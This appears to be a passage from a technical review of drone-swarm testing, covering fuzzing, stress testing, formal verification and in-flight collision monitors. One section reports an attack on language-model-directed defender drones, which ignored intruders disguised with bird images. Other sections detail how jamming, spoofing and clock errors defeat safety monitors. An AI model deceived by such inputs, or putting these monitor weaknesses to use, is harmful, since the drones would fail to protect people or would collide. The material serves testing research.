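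The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, had just set up a Range Strike Group to find new test sites and simplify approvals, or relax them where the risk was low. One of the group's leaders, Will Ryan, asked whether rules suited to the area around New York City should apply as strictly in remote Alaska. The unit also wanted small companies to test more often and alongside soldiers. It had considered holding its 2025 trial in Ukraine but could not get approval, and in Alaska it had to rely on jammers mostly more than 20 years old. An open-air test against obsolete equipment uses real radio waves but may still imitate a current opponent poorly.

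Ukraine has gone further in making test ranges easy to use. *Closing the Loop*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes ranges there with simple access procedures, professional evaluation and facilities for both drones and electronic warfare.

As of June 2026, companies could still wait 12 to 18 months for a US Army range, the Army's head of acquisition told reporters (DefenseScoop, *Army will 'open up' ranges for defense vendors to speed up testing*, 2026). In August, the Army opened four ranges in the United States to private companies, and one in Morocco through a partnership. A company can apply online without an existing government contract, but the Army does not guarantee a place or date (U.S. Army, *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*, 2026). West Cibola Range in Arizona was available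 only for testing drones and defences against them (Military Times, *Army opens test ranges to private industry*, 2026).

The most relevant addition for swarm testing is at Camp Grayling in Michigan, where the Army scheduled an "electromagnetic unreliability test event" for the week of 13 September 2026, with conditions modelled on the war in Ukraine. The Army expected to repeat it every three months, which would be much more frequent than NAVFEST, whose first two editions were two years apart. A developer could still wait up to three months to check a software fix at the next event, so most of the testing in between would have to use emulation.

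Local opposition may limit how far such sites can grow. Michigan Public's *Camp Grayling to test combat drones. Towns, hunters fear impact on area* (2026) reports that the state had earlier refused to let the camp add 162,000 acres for uses that included electronic warfare. Residents also objected to the closure of about 21,600 acres from 7 to 22 November 2026, during the hunting season, for an event at which soldiers would try out drones from 17 companies. The garrison commander, Colonel Lucas Lanczy, described the event as evaluation, not testing. He said that testing measures how a drone performs under specific conditions and produces reports, while evaluation determines whether soldiers need it. If the event follows that distinction, it may help the Army choose what to buy but produce little evidence about the conditions in which a drone fails.

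### A flight announcement without the test data

On 16 July 2026, L3Harris (2026), a US defence company, announced a flight test with Shield AI, which makes autonomy software. One or more uncrewed aircraft detected radio threats and shared the data through an L3Harris system called DiSCO. Shield AI's Hivemind software then sent the aircraft behind them along a safer route without human input. The companies called the flight a success and said it proved that Hivemind can shorten the time between detecting a threat and responding to it.

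The announcement does not give the number of attempts, the number of failures or the strength of the interference. It gives the number of aircraft only as "multiple" and does not name the test range. The same wording could describe a system that succeeded once after nine failures or one that succeeded in all ten attempts.

It is also unclear what the aircraft detected. In March, after a simulation that used some of the real hardware, L3Harris (2026) said the coming flights would use actual radio transmitters. The July announcement mentions "electromagnetic threats" on a live range but does not specify whether they were transmitters, simulated signals or a mixture. The CODE flights showed that a real aircraft on a live range can respond to a jammer that exists only in software.

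Even if the transmitters were real, the flight tested whether aircraft could avoid a threat, not whether they could work while jammed. The leading aircraft had to send a warning before the others could change course. L3Harris does not report whether anyone tested a failure of that link, or what happened if they did.

Testers may have good reasons to keep the strength of the interference secret, since it could help an enemy work out what the system can withstand. Publishing the number of attempts and failures would reveal much less. DARPA published the number of aircraft and runs in its 2019 demonstration, but not how close the aircraft came to failing in each run. A useful summary of a swarm test would also include the share of messages lost, the smallest distance between aircraft and every time a safety pilot took over.

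## How do testers search for failures that nobody listed?

A fixed list of scenarios, even a covering array, contains only conditions that its designers chose in advance. In search-based testing, the result of each simulated run determines what the next run will try. The method works as a loop:

1. Run a simulated mission with some disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a lost message or a false position.
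2. Score the run, usually by the smallest distance between a drone and anything it could hit.
3. Change the disturbance slightly and run the mission again.
4. Keep the change if the score moved closer to a collision. Otherwise, undo it.
5. Repeat until a collision occurs or the computing budget runs out.

Suppose a gust pushes a drone sideways as it flies past a tower. The drone passes 6 metres to the left of the tower with no gust, and 5 metres to the right with a 16-second gust. Testing only those two conditions would show two safe flights. But if the path changes smoothly with the length of the gust, some length in between must send the drone into the tower. A search for that length tries 8 seconds (2 metres to the left), then 12 seconds (2 metres to the right), then 10 seconds, when the drone hits the tower.

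Random sampling can find the same collision, but more slowly. If only gusts between 9.5 and 10.5 seconds are dangerous, about one random run in 16 ends in a collision. If the collision also depends on two other factors with equally narrow ranges, about one run in 4,096 does. But random sampling needs no score, so a badly chosen score cannot steer the search away from failures. The Department of Defense recommends a version called automatic domain randomization, in which software randomly varies factors such as weather, terrain and sensor noise. It warns that the team needs expertise to choose realistic ranges.

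Fuzzing means automatically running a system on many altered inputs to make it fail. Most fuzzers look for software crashes and favour inputs that reach new parts of the code. This is little help with a swarm, because a drone can fly into a tower while its code runs normally.

### SwarmFuzz

Yao and colleagues, whose simulation of drone 4 and drone 5 was described earlier, built two fuzzers for swarms. Each test falsified one drone's position by a constant 5 or 10 metres, then checked whether a different drone crashed or stopped making progress. Crashes of the drone with the false position did not count.

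The team tested two controllers in simulation. The Vicsek controller, published in 2018 and flown on 30 real drones, kept a formation while flying past one obstacle to a destination. The Olfati-Saber controller, from 2002, explored an area with 14 obstacles. Without false positions, neither controller had a collision in any mission.

Both fuzzers first choose a pair of drones, one to receive the false position and one that might crash as a result. They then search for the timing that brings the second drone closest to a collision. They do this in different ways:

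- SwarmFuzzGraph maps how strongly each drone influences the others in one normal run. It pairs the most influential drones with those that pass closest to the obstacle, then adjusts the timing in whichever direction reduces the distance.
- SwarmFuzzBinary tries every pair. It keeps those in which the second drone changes the side on which it passes an object, then repeatedly halves the range of timings, as in the gust example.

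The table shows the percentage of missions in which each fuzzer found at least one failure, out of 100 missions per row.

| Drones | Position error | Vicsek, Graph | Vicsek, Binary | Olfati-Saber, Graph | Olfati-Saber, Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 21 | 28 | 0 | 61 |
| 10 | 5 m | 36 | 42 | 0 | 87 |
| 15 | 5 m | 54 | 83 | 0 | 97 |
| 5 | 10 m | 49 | 49 | 0 | 75 |
| 10 | 10 m | 59 | 65 | 0 | 99 |
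| 15 | 10 m | 74 | 94 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | | 48.8 | 60.2 | 0 | 86.5 |

SwarmFuzzGraph is designed to report a mission as resilient if it finds no failure. It found none with the Olfati-Saber controller, so it would have reported every mission as resilient. SwarmFuzzBinary then found failures in 519 of 600 missions with the same settings. Yao and colleagues explain that SwarmFuzzGraph's map did not suit the layout of those swarms and that its timing adjustments could overshoot. Another possible reason is its score, which measured distance to the obstacle, while the collisions SwarmFuzzBinary found in this controller were between drones.

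In one case, the false position drew a drone towards an obstacle. The drone, hemmed in by others, stopped to avoid the obstacle, and another drone flew into it. Drone 5 crashed because the Vicsek controller gives formation priority over avoiding obstacles. The Olfati-Saber controller has the opposite priority and failed more often, so swapping the priorities would not be a simple fix.

The percentages show how often some well-timed false position could cause a failure. They are not accident rates, because the fuzzers searched specifically for that timing. They also do not prove that larger swarms are inherently more dangerous, since all the swarms started within the same 50-metre range and the larger ones were therefore more crowded.

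Each simulated run took about two minutes. With five drones and a 10-metre error in the Vicsek controller, SwarmFuzzGraph needed about seven runs on average and found failures in 49% of missions. A random search used nearly all of its 20 permitted runs and found failures in 8%. Choosing only the pair intelligently found failures in 12%, and choosing only the timing intelligently found them in 5%, so most of the benefit came from doing both. SwarmFuzzBinary took 4.2 times as long as SwarmFuzzGraph. SwarmFuzzBinary's comparison with random timing is hard to interpret because the paper reports both that random timing found no failures in the Vicsek controller and that it did almost as well as the full tool.

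The experiment also used a fixed length and fixed obstacles for each type of mission, a constant false offset, and no wind or other environmental noise. Wind could prevent a failure that depends on precise timing, or cause a new one. Both controllers used only satellite positions to avoid collisions, so a drone with a camera or rangefinder might have stopped in time. These limits make the percentages poor predictions for a real swarm, but they matter less to a developer who wants a repeatable example of a design flaw.

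### Looking for the most likely failure

A search can find failures that are possible but too improbable to justify a redesign. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, addressed this by including probability in the score:

score = sum of log(probability of each disturbance) + bonus for a failure − closest distance if there was no failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one collision requires a single 1-in-1,000 gust, and another requires three independent 1-in-100 gusts in a row. The base-10 logarithms of the gust probabilities add up to −3 for the first collision and −6 for the second, so the search ranks the first collision higher, as it is a thousand times as likely.

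The search builds a tree of possible sequences of disturbances. It uses most of its runs on branches that have scored well, but some on branches it has rarely tried. It only needs to control the simulator's random numbers, so it can test software whose code is secret.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. Most of the failures involved very unusual flying, such as a pilot first manoeuvring against the system's instruction. The team also chose starting positions likely to cause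 trouble, so the 18% figure does not estimate how often these failures would happen in real flights.

One of the three-aircraft failures is relevant to swarms. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, all of them could receive conflicting messages and end up following the same climb rate, which left them no farther apart in height. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it. A rule that works for all 28 pairs in a swarm of eight drones may still fail for some of the 56 groups of three.

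Testers can also use the method to compare two versions of a system. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 flight sequences in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor did not. A search for sequences in which only the predecessor failed found 39. A swarm team could do the same after a software update to find cases that the old version handled better.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to software that predicts an airliner's path. They found more failures than the baseline methods did, and the failures they found were more likely to occur. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers have since extended the approach to self-driving cars and language models.

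Its main weakness for swarms is that these probabilities do not apply to an opponent, who can time the jamming to do the most harm. The team could assign probabilities to wind and equipment faults while letting the search choose the opponent's actions freely.

### Human attackers

The Department of Defense recommends red teams, groups of people who play the attacker, but its guidebook gives no results from one. The nearest example is the expert review of an uncrewed aircraft's test flights mentioned earlier, although those experts analysed the procedures and did not attack the aircraft. For each command, they considered what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, badly timed, or applied for too long or too briefly. Reviewers using this method on a swarm's return-home command would ask what happens if only half the drones receive it.

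*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) describes an attack that shows what human ideas can add, although the paper does not present it as a red-team exercise. Language models directed four simulated defenders against four intruders, using text and a picture of each flying object. The researchers replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of drones built from preserved birds. Some photographs showed a person holding the drone.

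GPT-6.1 Sol, the more capable of the two models tested, ignored intruders in 1% of its decisions in one type of team and 16% in the other before the change, and in 59% and 61% afterwards. The number of intruders destroyed, out of 20, fell from 20 to 4 in the first team and from 14 to 2 in the second. Adding a one-sentence warning to the instructions that some intruders might look like birds cut the share of decisions that ignored intruders to 0% and 25%. These figures are rough because the tests used only five starting positions. The warning also described the exact disguise used, so it may not help against a different one.

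A search limited to positions and message delays would have missed this weakness, because finding it required someone to think of changing the pictures.

### Learned controllers under lost and false messages

Machine learning produces controllers from examples or trial and error. Engineers cannot tell from reading the resulting program which conditions will make it fail, so they depend heavily on tests.

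*EgoSwarm* (2026) presents a controller that learned partly from demonstrations by groups of people. The test deleted 30% of messages at random and delayed the rest by an extra 100 milliseconds. The average success rate across three tasks fell from 72.2% to 66.7%. The published percentages are consistent with 30 attempts at each task, in which case the drop amounts to 5 attempts out of 90 and could easily be due to chance. The test also dropped each message independently of the others, and its loss rate was lower than the 40% that Phillips and colleagues measured outdoors.

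In *UC-PSRO* (2026), the most successful learned controller had trained with simulated message loss, and its success rate rose from 35% with no loss to 62% with 75% loss. This may be because it had learned to work without messages and used them badly when they arrived. A simple rule-based controller succeeded in nearly every mission, although it lost more drones and had direct access to the target's location. A test that measured only the effect of jamming would give the learned controller an excellent result, even though it failed in about two thirds of missions with perfect communications.

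Ullah and colleagues ran their main experiment without pictures, using a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Four defenders protected an area for 40 seconds against two or four intruders. The researchers compared three types of team. In the first, a single commander assigned every task. In the second, the defenders bid for tasks in an auction, and a conventional program resolved conflicts. In the third, each defender chose its own tasks. They ran 900 simulated episodes under five network conditions. Excluding episodes with false reports, intruders got through 32% of the time against the commander team, 15% against the auction team and 29% against the independent team.

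The table shows how many percentage points each network problem added to the share of episodes with a breach, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Network problem | Commander | Auction | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst losses | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
| False reports from one defender | +12 (−4 to +27) | +5 (−6 to +16) | +3 (−14 to +21) |
| Short radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | −2 (−13 to +10) | +12 (−3 to +26) |

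Only one of the nine intervals excludes zero, so most of these effects could be chance. Losing messages independently, at the same average rate as the bursts, changed each team's result by at most 2 points. This is some evidence that deleting messages independently, as the *EgoSwarm* test did, may be too easy a test.

The choice of model also mattered. Under false reports, intruders got past the Gemini commander in 22 of 60 episodes and past the GPT-6.1 Sol commander in 4. A test result therefore applies only to the model tested. If the drones use a model on a company's servers, the company could change it without altering any file on the drones, so the team's checksums would still match.

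The simulator made the task easier than real flight in two ways. It paused while the models ran, typically for 2 seconds with Gemini and 5.7 seconds with GPT-6.1 Sol. A real drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 57 metres during the longer pause. The program that kept the defenders apart also had everyone's true position, so false reports could send a defender to the wrong place but could not make two defenders collide.

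*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tested the effect of false position reports in a simulation of drones directed by language models. The drones swerved to avoid neighbours that were actually elsewhere, the formation broke up, and the mission failed. With the paper's defence switched on, the formation stayed close to its normal shape despite the same false reports.

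Language models pose another problem for automated searches. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out that the same input can produce different swarm behaviour. If two drones come closer together after the disturbance is changed, the cause may be the change or a different answer from the model. The team needs to repeat each run and compare averages, which multiplies the work. It should also record the model's answers, as Ullah and colleagues did, so that engineers can replay a failure exactly.

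### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of their two-aircraft encounters. They note that either no near collision was possible or the search failed to find one. In most of the cases where SwarmFuzzGraph found no failure in the Olfati-Saber controller, a failure existed and the search had missed it.

An empty search depends on four choices:

- **The simulator.** If it delivers every message, no search can find a failure caused by packet loss.
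- **The permitted disturbances.** SwarmFuzz used constant position errors, so it could not find failures that need a slowly growing one.
- **The score.** If a hidden programming error causes a crash only under one exact combination of inputs, every other run may keep the drones 10 metres apart. The score then gives the search no direction.
- **The budget.** SwarmFuzzGraph's discoveries levelled off after about 20 runs per pair, which could suggest that it had found everything. With 15 drones and a 5-metre error in the Vicsek controller, it found failures in 54% of missions, but SwarmFuzzBinary found them in 83%.

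Even a large random sample can easily miss a rare failure. If one input in 10,000 causes a collision, 1,000 random runs have a 90% chance of missing it. At two minutes each, those runs take 33 hours. A guided search may do much better, but this calculation doesn't apply to it, because each run depends on the ones before it.

A team can test how well its search finds faults by planting some in the controller. For example, an engineer could reverse a direction in the lost-link rule, or make one drone ignore old timestamps, without telling the people running the search. If they find only two of ten planted faults, then finding none in the unmodified controller is weak evidence that it has none. Finding all ten makes that evidence stronger, but only for faults similar to the planted ones.

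When a search finds a failure, the team should add it to the fixed list of tests it reruns after each code change.

### Proof within a model

Unlike searching, formal verification can show that a failure is impossible, either by mathematical proof or by checking every possible case. The result applies to a model of the system, and the model has to be simple enough to analyse.

Suppose each of eight drones is always in one of five modes: searching, hovering, returning, landing or switched off. The group then has 5⁸ = 390,625 possible combinations of modes. A program called a model checker starts from the combination at take-off, lists every combination that could come next, and repeats this for each new combination until it finds no more. If none of them has two drones landing in the same area, the team has proved that this cannot happen in the model. If one does, the program can show the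 sequence of steps that led to it.

There can be too many cases to check. If the model also records whether each of the 56 one-way radio links is working, the number of combinations grows by a factor of 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion. Some checkers skip impossible cases, and theorem provers can handle whole groups of cases at once. But Lee and colleagues note that engineers often have to simplify the model or check only part of the system. When a theorem prover finds no proof, the property may be false, or it may be true and the program failed to prove it. The Department of Defense also warns that formal verification may not suit systems with complicated physical interactions.

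Formal verification is therefore better suited to the rules for lost links, landing areas and changes of mode than to eight drones flying in gusty wind. It can also give a search more precise targets. For example, a proof that drones stay 3 metres apart might apply only if every reported position is accurate to within 2 metres, so it would not cover the 5-metre errors in SwarmFuzz. The team can then search for anything that causes a position error larger than 2 metres, even in missions where no drones come close to colliding.

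## Can a safety monitor running in flight cover untested conditions?

A proof that eight drones will stay apart may assume that every reported position is accurate to within 2 metres. Nobody can guarantee that accuracy before take-off, but software on each drone, called a runtime monitor, can check for danger during the flight and trigger a safe action when the system is about to break a limit.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS predicted the path of a pull-up, compared it with a terrain map, and took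 over when that path was about to meet the ground. It could do this without identifying the cause of the dive.

### A simple check on a complicated controller

Many monitors follow a design called Simplex, which has four parts:

- The main controller does the work and may be too complicated to verify, for example because it is a neural network.
- The monitor checks whether the vehicle is still safe.
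- The fallback controller performs a simple manoeuvre, such as braking, that engineers can verify.
- The switch passes on the fallback's commands when the monitor detects danger, and the main controller's commands otherwise.

The monitor has to act before the vehicle breaks the limit. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the designer first defines a safe region, which excludes outcomes such as collisions. This region contains a smaller recovery region, from which the fallback can always keep the vehicle safe.

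Suppose a drone has to stay 3 metres from a wall. It flies straight at the wall at 10 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and takes half a second to react. It needs this much room:

limit + speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 3 + 5 + 10 = 18 metres

At 15 metres from the wall, the drone has not broken the limit, but it can no longer avoid doing so.

The formula does not refer to the main controller, so engineers can update that controller without verifying the monitor again, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. Engineers may not even have to prove the fallback safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s despite sometimes giving unsafe commands.

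The monitor does need accurate measurements. In the wall example, it needs the drone's speed, its distance from the wall, and how hard it can brake with its current load and in the current wind. To prevent collisions between drones, it also needs the neighbours' positions and speeds, which usually arrive by radio. CODE's watchdog needed none of this because it only compared commands with a permitted list, but it could not have stopped a permitted command from causing a collision.

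### Stopping is not always safe

Hobbs and colleagues describe two common fallbacks. A vehicle that can stop, such as a car or a hovering drone, comes to rest in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, so it flies in circles. At 30 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, each circle is about 180 metres across, and eight aircraft would need separate circles or different heights.

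Hovering drones need less space, but stopping can still cause a crash. In one of the failures SwarmFuzz found, a drone hit another that had stopped to avoid an obstacle. Hovering also drains the battery, and a drone that lands immediately may come down on a road or in water.

The designer also has to decide when the main controller gets control back. If it takes over as soon as the danger passes, it may steer straight back towards the same obstacle, and the drone will keep switching between flying and braking. Waiting for a person to release the drone prevents this, but under jamming the release command may not reach it.

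Unnecessary interventions are a further problem. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study of when a pull-up would feel necessary, pilots dived towards the ground and recovered when they became uncomfortable. The designers then set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery. In a swarm, a false alarm can also be dangerous, because it leaves a stationary drone in the path of those behind it.

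### Eight drones that share their possible positions

In their eight-drone experiment, Phillips and colleagues tested a monitor outdoors, which is unusual. They surveyed 330 papers from five years of four conferences, and only about 26 included an outdoor experiment.

Their monitor uses reachable sets. A reachable set is all the positions and speeds a vehicle could have within a stated time, given what is known of it now. The monitor repeats four steps every half second:

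1. Each drone calculates its reachable set for the next 4 seconds and simplifies it to a box.
2. It broadcasts the box to the other drones.
3. Each drone that receives the box checks whether it has expired and, if not, whether it overlaps its own.
4. If the boxes overlap, the drone brakes and hovers until ground control sends an all-clear.

Suppose two drones are 70 metres apart and flying towards each other at 10 metres per second. Each can cover 40 metres in 4 seconds, so their boxes overlap and both drones brake.

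The box starts from the drone's satellite-navigation position, with a 1.5-metre margin for error, and extends in the direction the drone is already moving. It does not cover every manoeuvre the drone could make. For example, a hovering drone that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared travels 16 metres in 4 seconds, while a prediction based on its current speed would have it stay in place. If the next broadcast arrives, it corrects the prediction.

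The box can also be too large. It covers all 4 seconds at once, so two drones that will cross the same point 3 seconds apart can trigger an alarm. The software starts with a rough box and uses any remaining calculation time to shrink it. In one example, two rough boxes overlapped, but the more accurate ones did not. The paper does not report how often the monitor stopped drones unnecessarily.

The team chose the 4-second prediction in a simulator without packet loss, before it found the 40% packet loss in the outdoor flights. Each drone's longest recorded delay was between 0.58 and 0.97 seconds in the first phase and between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds in the second. The paper does not explain the increase.

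The flights took place over 7,800 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch. The drones followed a target on the ground until the team ordered them all to the same point. The monitor detected all 140 collisions this would have caused, on average 3.2 seconds in advance, and the drones avoided every one. This is strong evidence that the method can work on small, cheap computers and radios. Judging how strongly these 140 successes support a claim about future flights requires a separate statistical analysis.

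Some warnings could have been much shorter than the 3.2-second average, and the paper does not give the shortest. The test was also easier in one respect than an ordinary collision course, because all eight drones were heading for one point and each could receive a warning from any of seven neighbours. Once all their boxes overlap, the chance of losing all seven messages in one round is only 0.4⁷, or about 0.2%, if losses are independent. If only two drones are about to collide, each depends on messages from the other.

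Between the phases, the team also fixed the calculation that had overrun its time budget. The software had been starting another, slower round whenever any time was left, so the team made it first predict how long that round would take. The team estimated that each computer was fast enough to check messages from nearly 4,000 drones, but that a much smaller swarm would overload the radio network.

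### Are five messages enough?

When a drone misses a message, the monitor has to wait for the next one. Phillips and colleagues calculated how often the drones should broadcast, starting from their figure of a 99% chance that at least one of five messages arrives (1 − 0.4⁵).

There are four intervals between the first message and the fifth. They have to fit into the prediction time, minus the time the messages take to arrive:

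4 × interval = prediction time − delay

interval = (prediction time − delay) ÷ 4

This result follows from the paper's second-to-last step, but the paper's final formula adds the delay instead of subtracting it. Under that formula, drones with slower radios could broadcast less often. With a 4-second prediction and the longest recorded delay of 2.772 seconds, the printed formula gives an interval of 1.69 seconds. The corrected formula gives 0.31 seconds, which is shorter than the half-second interval the team used.

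At half-second intervals, only three messages fit into the remaining 1.228 seconds, so the chance of a warning is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. This is optimistic because it counts a message that arrives just before the collision. Suppose a drone brakes steadily from 10 metres per second to a stop in 2 seconds. It travels 10 metres while braking, a distance it would cover in 1 second at its original speed, so a useful warning has to arrive at least 1 second before the collision.

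| Delay | Messages before the collision | Chance of at least one | Messages in time to brake | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, a typical average | 8 | 99.9% | 6 | 99.6% |
| 0.97 s, longest in the first phase | 7 | 99.8% | 5 | 99% |
| 2.772 s, longest in the second phase | 3 | 94% | 1 | 60% |

The last row is pessimistic because it assumes every message takes as long as the slowest one recorded. With typical delays, the half-second interval is short enough. The error therefore does not undermine the flight results, but another team using the printed formula with slow radios could choose a dangerously long interval.

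Both ways of restoring the 99% figure have drawbacks. Broadcasting every 0.31 seconds would increase the swarm's traffic from 16 messages a second to about 26, which could cause more losses on a crowded channel. Keeping the half-second interval would require predicting about 4.8 seconds ahead, or 5.8 with time to brake, which would make the boxes longer and cause more false alarms.

### When jamming outlasts the warning

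All these percentages assume that each message is lost independently of the others. If a burst of jamming blocks every message for the whole time a warning would be useful, there will be no warning, however often the drones broadcast.

Suppose two drones are flying towards each other, each at 10 metres per second, and jamming begins when they are 90 metres apart. Their boxes do not overlap yet, because each extends only about 40 metres ahead. When the jamming ends 4 seconds later, the drones are 10 metres apart. They need 20 metres to stop, so they collide even if the next message arrives instantly.

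The monitor gives no alarm in the meantime, because it brakes only when it receives a box that overlaps its own. Phillips and colleagues write that the drone's safety is at best uncertain when a message arrives too late to be useful, but their software still lets the drone continue.

Predicting 10 seconds ahead would give a warning before this burst began, but the box for a drone at top speed would be at least 100 metres long. If the test area was square, each side was only about 88 metres, so false alarms would be almost constant.

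A safer rule would treat silence as a possible danger. The monitor could keep a neighbour's last known position and assume the neighbour might have flown in any direction since. After 3 seconds of silence at up to 10 metres per second, the neighbour could be anywhere within 30 metres of that position. The drone would brake only if it was about to enter that area, so drones already far apart could continue for longer. Stopping after five missed messages in a row would be too strict, because at 40% loss some drone in the group would stop about every 1.5 seconds.

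This rule would prevent the collision in the example, but it would also let a jammer halt the swarm. That may be acceptable during a parcel delivery but disastrous during a rescue. Phillips and colleagues' drones also hover until they receive an all-clear, which arrives on a separate radio. Jamming the mesh might not block the all-clear, but a jammer that affected both radios could keep the drones hovering until their batteries ran low.

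### When the position is false

The reachable set is only as accurate as the position it starts from. Suppose two drones are hovering 3 metres apart, and spoofing makes one report a position 10 metres farther away, so their reported positions are 13 metres apart. If the boxes are not much larger than the 1.5-metre margin, they do not overlap, and neither monitor detects a problem. A different false position could make the boxes overlap when the drones are far apart, and both would stop unnecessarily.

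If spoofing shifts the whole swarm together, the monitor can still keep the drones from hitting each other, but it cannot stop the group from drifting into a building.

A larger margin would cover larger errors. For the monitor to tolerate a 10-metre error in any drone's position, every box would have to extend at least 10 metres in each direction. Two hovering drones would then trigger an alarm whenever their reported positions were less than 20 metres apart, which would rule out close formations. Even that margin would not be enough if spoofing gradually pulled a drone farther off course.

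Spoofing can make the fallback fail along with the monitor. A hovering drone often uses its satellite position to correct for wind, so a false position that moves east can make the drone drift west while it reports that it is stationary.

False satellite signals can also carry the wrong time. The drones set their clocks from satellites at startup and use those clocks to decide whether a box has expired. A drone whose clock is more than 4 seconds ahead of the others' would treat every incoming box as expired. It would never brake for a neighbour, even though its radio and collision calculation were working normally.

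Hobbs and colleagues similarly warn that if an aircraft's navigation failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore prevent it from acting when a system it depends on has failed, but this leaves the aircraft without the monitor's protection. A drone without a pilot needs another fallback, such as controlling its height with a barometer and avoiding nearby objects with a camera or rangefinder.

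### What the standard and the guidebook add

ASTM International's standard for this kind of system, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes the same basic parts as Simplex, plus an input manager that checks data before the monitor and the fallback use it. The input manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares measurements with one another. If the satellite position jumps 50 metres but the motion sensors show no movement, it could mark the position as unreliable. The fallback may use only data that has passed these checks. A slow, consistent spoofing attack might still pass them.

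The standard defines coverage as the conditions in which the monitor can detect danger and a fallback can deal with it. Suppose a monitor works with up to 40% packet loss, and its fallback can hold a drone still in winds of up to 12 metres per second. The system covers 30% loss in a wind of 10 metres per second, but not 60% loss in calm air or 20% loss in a gale.

ASTM requires designers to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage. This is hard to guarantee for a swarm under attack, because an enemy can push packet loss above 40% during a flight. The monitor should therefore also measure packet loss and wind, and start the fallback before either exceeds its limit.

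Designers must also account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. The five-message calculation leaves out the time needed to brake, so it would not meet this requirement by itself. According to the standard, a fallback can also start but fail to keep the aircraft within its limits.

ASTM offers in-flight monitoring as an alternative to proving complicated software safe during development, but says designers should not use it to make up for a poor main controller. ASTM wrote its guidance mainly for a single monitoring system, though several can operate together if they do not try to control the same output. Eight monitors that each control their own drone meet that condition, but one drone's emergency stop can still block another's path.

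The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes a runtime monitor as a predictable "wrapper" around the software under test, with the authority to put the vehicle into a safe state. This lets a team try more aggressive manoeuvres and test software whose inner workings it cannot inspect. The guidebook warns that monitoring uses computing power, that the monitor itself must be verified, and that defining the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions is very difficult.

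It also claims that monitors allow broader testing "without increased risk". That is too strong, since a team that trusts the monitor enough to fly drones closer together takes on the risk that the monitor will fail.

### Replacing scenarios with assumptions

The best argument for a monitor is that it does not need a list of everything that could go wrong. A covering array for ten factors leaves most of the 59,049 combinations untested, and a search may miss a rare failure. A monitor only has to detect that two drones are about to collide, whether the cause is a programming error, a strange output from a neural network or a combination of faults that nobody considered. In Phillips and colleagues' flights, the cause was a deliberately bad command, which the monitor did not need to recognise as bad.

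The monitor can therefore cover untested conditions, as long as its assumptions hold in them. However, the conditions most likely to disrupt the main controller can also break those assumptions. In the earlier example with four factors, the drones collided only when packet loss, delay, wind and satellite navigation were all at their worst. Those conditions would also impair Phillips and colleagues' monitor. Packet loss would remove its warnings, delay would leave less time to brake, wind would push drones outside their boxes, and lost navigation would start the boxes in the wrong place.

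A short list of assumptions is still much easier to test than thousands of scenarios. A team could try to break each one directly:

| Assumption | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Each position is accurate to within 1.5 metres | Emulate jamming and spoofing, and compare positions with an independent tracker |
| A warning arrives in time | Send just two drones towards each other and block messages in bursts |
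| Drones keep roughly to their current course | Order a sharp turn just after a broadcast |
| The clocks agree | Set one drone's clock several seconds ahead |
| The drones can stop in time | Brake from top speed with the heaviest load and the strongest permitted wind |

The team should run the most dangerous of these tests in simulation first.

Even a monitor whose assumptions all hold protects only against the dangers it checks for. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such systems concentrate on immediate dangers such as collisions and do not check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission. Eight drones could stay safely apart while flying too far out to sea to return on their remaining battery. Preventing that requires a separate check that compares each drone's battery charge with the distance home and the wind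 along the way.

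## How much confidence does a clean test record justify?

Phillips and colleagues report that their collision monitor succeeded all 140 times. A clean record like this supports only an upper limit on the failure rate and doesn't show that the rate is zero. A monitor that fails once in 200 attempts would still have about an even chance of completing 140 without a failure.

### Deriving the limit

Suppose every run fails with the same probability p, and no run affects another. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

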